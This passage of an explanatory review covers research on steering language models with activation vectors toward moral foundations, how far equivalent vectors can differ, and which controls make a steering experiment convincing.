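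Loyalty rose slightly under the push towards betrayal, which should have lowered it. The last column shows how much of the change depended on the sign of the push. It is half the difference between the two changes, calculated here from the published scores. Loyalty, authority and purity have nearly equal values, while care and fairness have negative ones. The direction may therefore distinguish the groups of foundations that the theory predicts, but not loyalty from authority.

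Most of the remaining change was that the foundation scores moved closer together. The gap between Gemma's highest and lowest scores was 12.6 points before steering, 3.7 after the push towards loyalty and 4.7 after the push towards betrayal. In the two Qwen3 models, the five scores became nearly equal, with all of them within 0.13 points of one another after the push towards loyalty.

A flatter profile can look like an improvement on another measure. Andersen and Dichas also calculated each profile's squared distance from the Norwegian average, adjusted for how much people vary. Steering Gemma towards betrayal reduced this distance from 5.42 to 1.87, so on this measure alone, the model became much more like an average Norwegian.

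These results are weak evidence of what a better loyalty direction could do. The direction came from one pair of sentences, so it includes many incidental differences between them, and Andersen and Dichas didn't search for the best layer. They chose the steering strength using another model, which later failed their attention check. They also steered with only one order of the rating scale, which could matter because Qwen3-8B passed the attention check with 99 per cent probability in the usual order but 30 per cent when the scale was reversed, apparently because it relied on the position of the digits. A simple push towards higher numbers can't explain Gemma's results, though, since its care and fairness scores fell.

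Even a clear rise in the loyalty score would have been weak evidence, because the questionnaire and the contrast sentences share vocabulary. The English version of the questionnaire includes items on betraying one's group, loyalty to one's family and love of one's country. A direction that made the model more responsive to "loyal", "betray" and "country" could raise those ratings without changing how the model rates a person who sells a friend's secrets. A better measure would describe such acts in plain language, without the words or objects of loyalty used in the contrast.

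### Steering five foundations in 14 models

Yu and colleagues got much more orderly results with directions built from about 200 vignettes per foundation. They measured the effects on the MFQ-2, a revised questionnaire with ratings from 1 to 5, using the model's average rating over the five possible answers. They set the steering strength as a fraction of the typical length of a hidden state, from −0.2 to 0.2, so that it was comparable across models.

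At the best layer, the matching score rose almost linearly with steering strength in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation. Steering at full strength raised the score by about 0.28 points in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B (slope 1.42) and about half a point in the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B (slope 2.62), but only 0.03 points in the base Mistral-7B (slope 0.13).

The figure of 68 out of 70 sounds more impressive than it is. For a small push of strength $\alpha$, almost any smooth outcome $y$ changes in a nearly straight line:

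$$y(h+\alpha v) \approx y(h) + \alpha\, g\cdot v$$

Here $g$ is the gradient, the direction in hidden-state space that raises the outcome fastest. A random direction would therefore often give a straight line too, with a positive slope about half the time. Yu and colleagues chose the layer with the steepest reliable positive slope, using the same questionnaire on which they reported the effect. With 30 or more layers to choose from, a random direction would probably have a positive slope in at least one. The size of the slopes is better evidence than their number, especially when they are compared with the slopes of random directions after the same search.

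Results on outcomes other than the MFQ-2 are more informative. Steering with a contrast between foundations also changed answers to a questionnaire based on Schwartz's values and to a single question about political views. The changes matched predictions from moral psychology, which links binding concerns to conservatism. Neither outcome repeats the MFQ-2's items, so that questionnaire's wording is less likely to explain the changes. Both still require a numerical answer on a scale, so the answer format may have contributed.

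The two studies differ in nearly everything that could affect steering, including the number of texts, the steering strength and the choice of layer. They also report different things. Yu and colleagues' slopes show how much each direction moved its own foundation's score, while the problem in the Norwegian study was that the other four scores moved. Comparing the studies would require a five-by-five table of each direction's effect on every foundation's score.

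### Different vectors with the same effect

A successful steering result doesn't identify a unique direction. In the formula above, the outcome depends on $v$ only through $g\cdot v$, so adding a vector perpendicular to $g$ to $v$ changes the direction but not the predicted effect. In a model with 4,096-dimensional hidden states, the direction can vary this way in 4,095 dimensions. If the added vector is also perpendicular to $v$ and three times as long, the new direction has a cosine of 0.32 with the old one.

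Gao and colleagues split each direction into a part that affects the choice between answer letters and a remainder. The first part had only 15.4 per cent of the squared length (a cosine of about 0.39 with the full direction), but on its own it produced 96.3 per cent of the letter effect. The remainder, with 84.6 per cent of the squared length, produced 1 per cent of the effect. Measuring the letter effect would therefore reveal almost nothing about most of the direction.

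This agrees with the earlier tests of five traits, in which clearly different vectors had indistinguishable effects on behaviour. It also helps explain why vectors optimised to change value-related choices could succeed without reproducing Schwartz's circle. But two vectors are equivalent only for the outcomes the researcher measured. Each additional independent outcome rules out some alternatives, and strong steering can reveal differences that the linear approximation hides. The argument also doesn't weaken evidence from other sources, such as scores on the two-by-two texts.

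Two vectors can have similar steering effects because they point in largely the same direction. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares two ways of building a vector that makes models acknowledge a hint in the prompt when they reason step by step. One uses the models' own graded reasoning and the other uses artificial examples. Their average effects differed by at most 0.02 in every model, but in Gemma-3 12B the two vectors had a cosine of 0.80, so both methods had found largely the same direction. The paper also reports no relationship between how well a probe detected acknowledgement and how well steering changed it, though with only four types of hint per model, the comparison could have missed a moderate relationship.

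Sparse autoencoder features don't settle what a steering vector means either. For each foundation, Yu and colleagues took the ten features closest to its direction and steered with their sum. In 17 of 20 combinations of model and foundation, this gave a steeper slope than the original direction, although each method used its own best layer. Many of the features they could interpret were narrower than the foundation, and some tracked topics. One authority feature responded to mentions of governments and national leaders, and one care feature responded to early childhood development.

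The gap between steering and interpretation is clearest for loyalty. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the summed features moved the loyalty score noticeably, while the original direction had little effect. But Yu and colleagues could not confidently match any individual feature to loyalty in any of the four models. They suggest that their sample of 50,000 web documents contained too few relevant passages. The autoencoder may also contribute to a poor match, since the autoencoders that Liga and colleagues tested captured little of the difference between the two versions of a moral pair. A mismatch between a vector and a feature is therefore weak evidence against either one.

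### Controls for a steering experiment

The usual control is a random direction of equal length, which is easy to beat. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with the gradient $g$, so a steering vector whose cosine with $g$ is only 0.1 would have about six times the effect. Beating random directions shows that the vector affects the outcome, but not that it does so through the concept. Gao and colleagues also used random vectors with the same pattern of variation as real hidden states. This is a harder test because such vectors are less likely to push the model into states it rarely produces.

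A keyword-only direction, estimated from the two-by-two texts that lack the concept, is a more demanding comparison. The builder scales it to the length of the concept direction and steers with each. If both change the outcome equally, the result is no evidence that the concept direction contains more than the keyword. The keyword-only direction serves the same purpose as the letter count in the study of moral contagion.

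Gao and colleagues ran an equivalent control for answer letters. They built a vector only from the gradients that make one letter more likely than another, and scaled it to the same length as the original direction. Its letter effect was 0.417, compared with 0.215 for the original. The vector thus reproduced the pattern at nearly twice the size, even though it had no information about social norms beyond whatever those gradients contained.

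Measuring unrelated outcomes shows whether steering affects answers in general. Yu and colleagues measured accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and found that it fell by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models they tested with the foundation directions. General damage is therefore an unlikely explanation for their results. The test is weaker evidence of specificity, because a direction that raised every rating on a questionnaire might leave factual knowledge intact. A closer control would use the same rating scale for questions with no moral content, such as how relevant the weather is to choosing a coat.

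Measuring a competing moral outcome is an even stricter test. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) scores answers for two rival ethical frameworks while steering towards one or the other. In OLMo and Qwen, the two vectors of a pair either moved both scores in the same direction on new situations or left both unchanged. In Llama, they moved both scores in the same direction on one new set of situations and had almost no effect on another. Anyone who measured only the intended framework's score could have mistaken a general change in the answers for support for that framework.

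The builder should also try several strengths with both signs. If a direction represents a concept, positive and negative signs should move the outcome in opposite ways, at least at moderate strengths. Liga and colleagues required opposite changes of at least a tenth of the usual difference between the two versions of a pair. If both signs make the answers less varied, as they did in the Norwegian study, the steering is probably disrupting the model. Very strong steering can do this to any model. In one of the Norwegian models, the number of different answers fell from four to one as the strength rose from 5 to 20.

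Finally, the model should be able to answer without using a moral word. Liga and colleagues designed such a task for testing attention heads. The prompt listed the better and worse versions of a pair as options A and B, and the model completed a sentence by naming the option it would choose. The models picked the better version in a median of 90 per cent of pairs. In a comparison task, the model had to identify which of the same two options contained a particular word.

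In Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-3B, removing the ten heads that contribute to moral answers eliminated the preference for the better option, but it also eliminated the preference for the correct option in a comparison task that only required finding a word. The moral result is therefore not strong evidence that these heads were necessary for evaluation in particular. In Llama-3.1-8B, the loss was 44 per cent for the moral choice and 15 per cent for the word search, so the heads seemed to matter more for evaluation in that model.

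A builder could steer the model while asking, in the same format, whether the woman who sold the secrets or a woman who sold her own furniture should look after a spare key. The options need to appear in both orders. Otherwise, a disloyalty direction that makes the answer "A" more likely would seem to change which woman the model treats as trustworthy.
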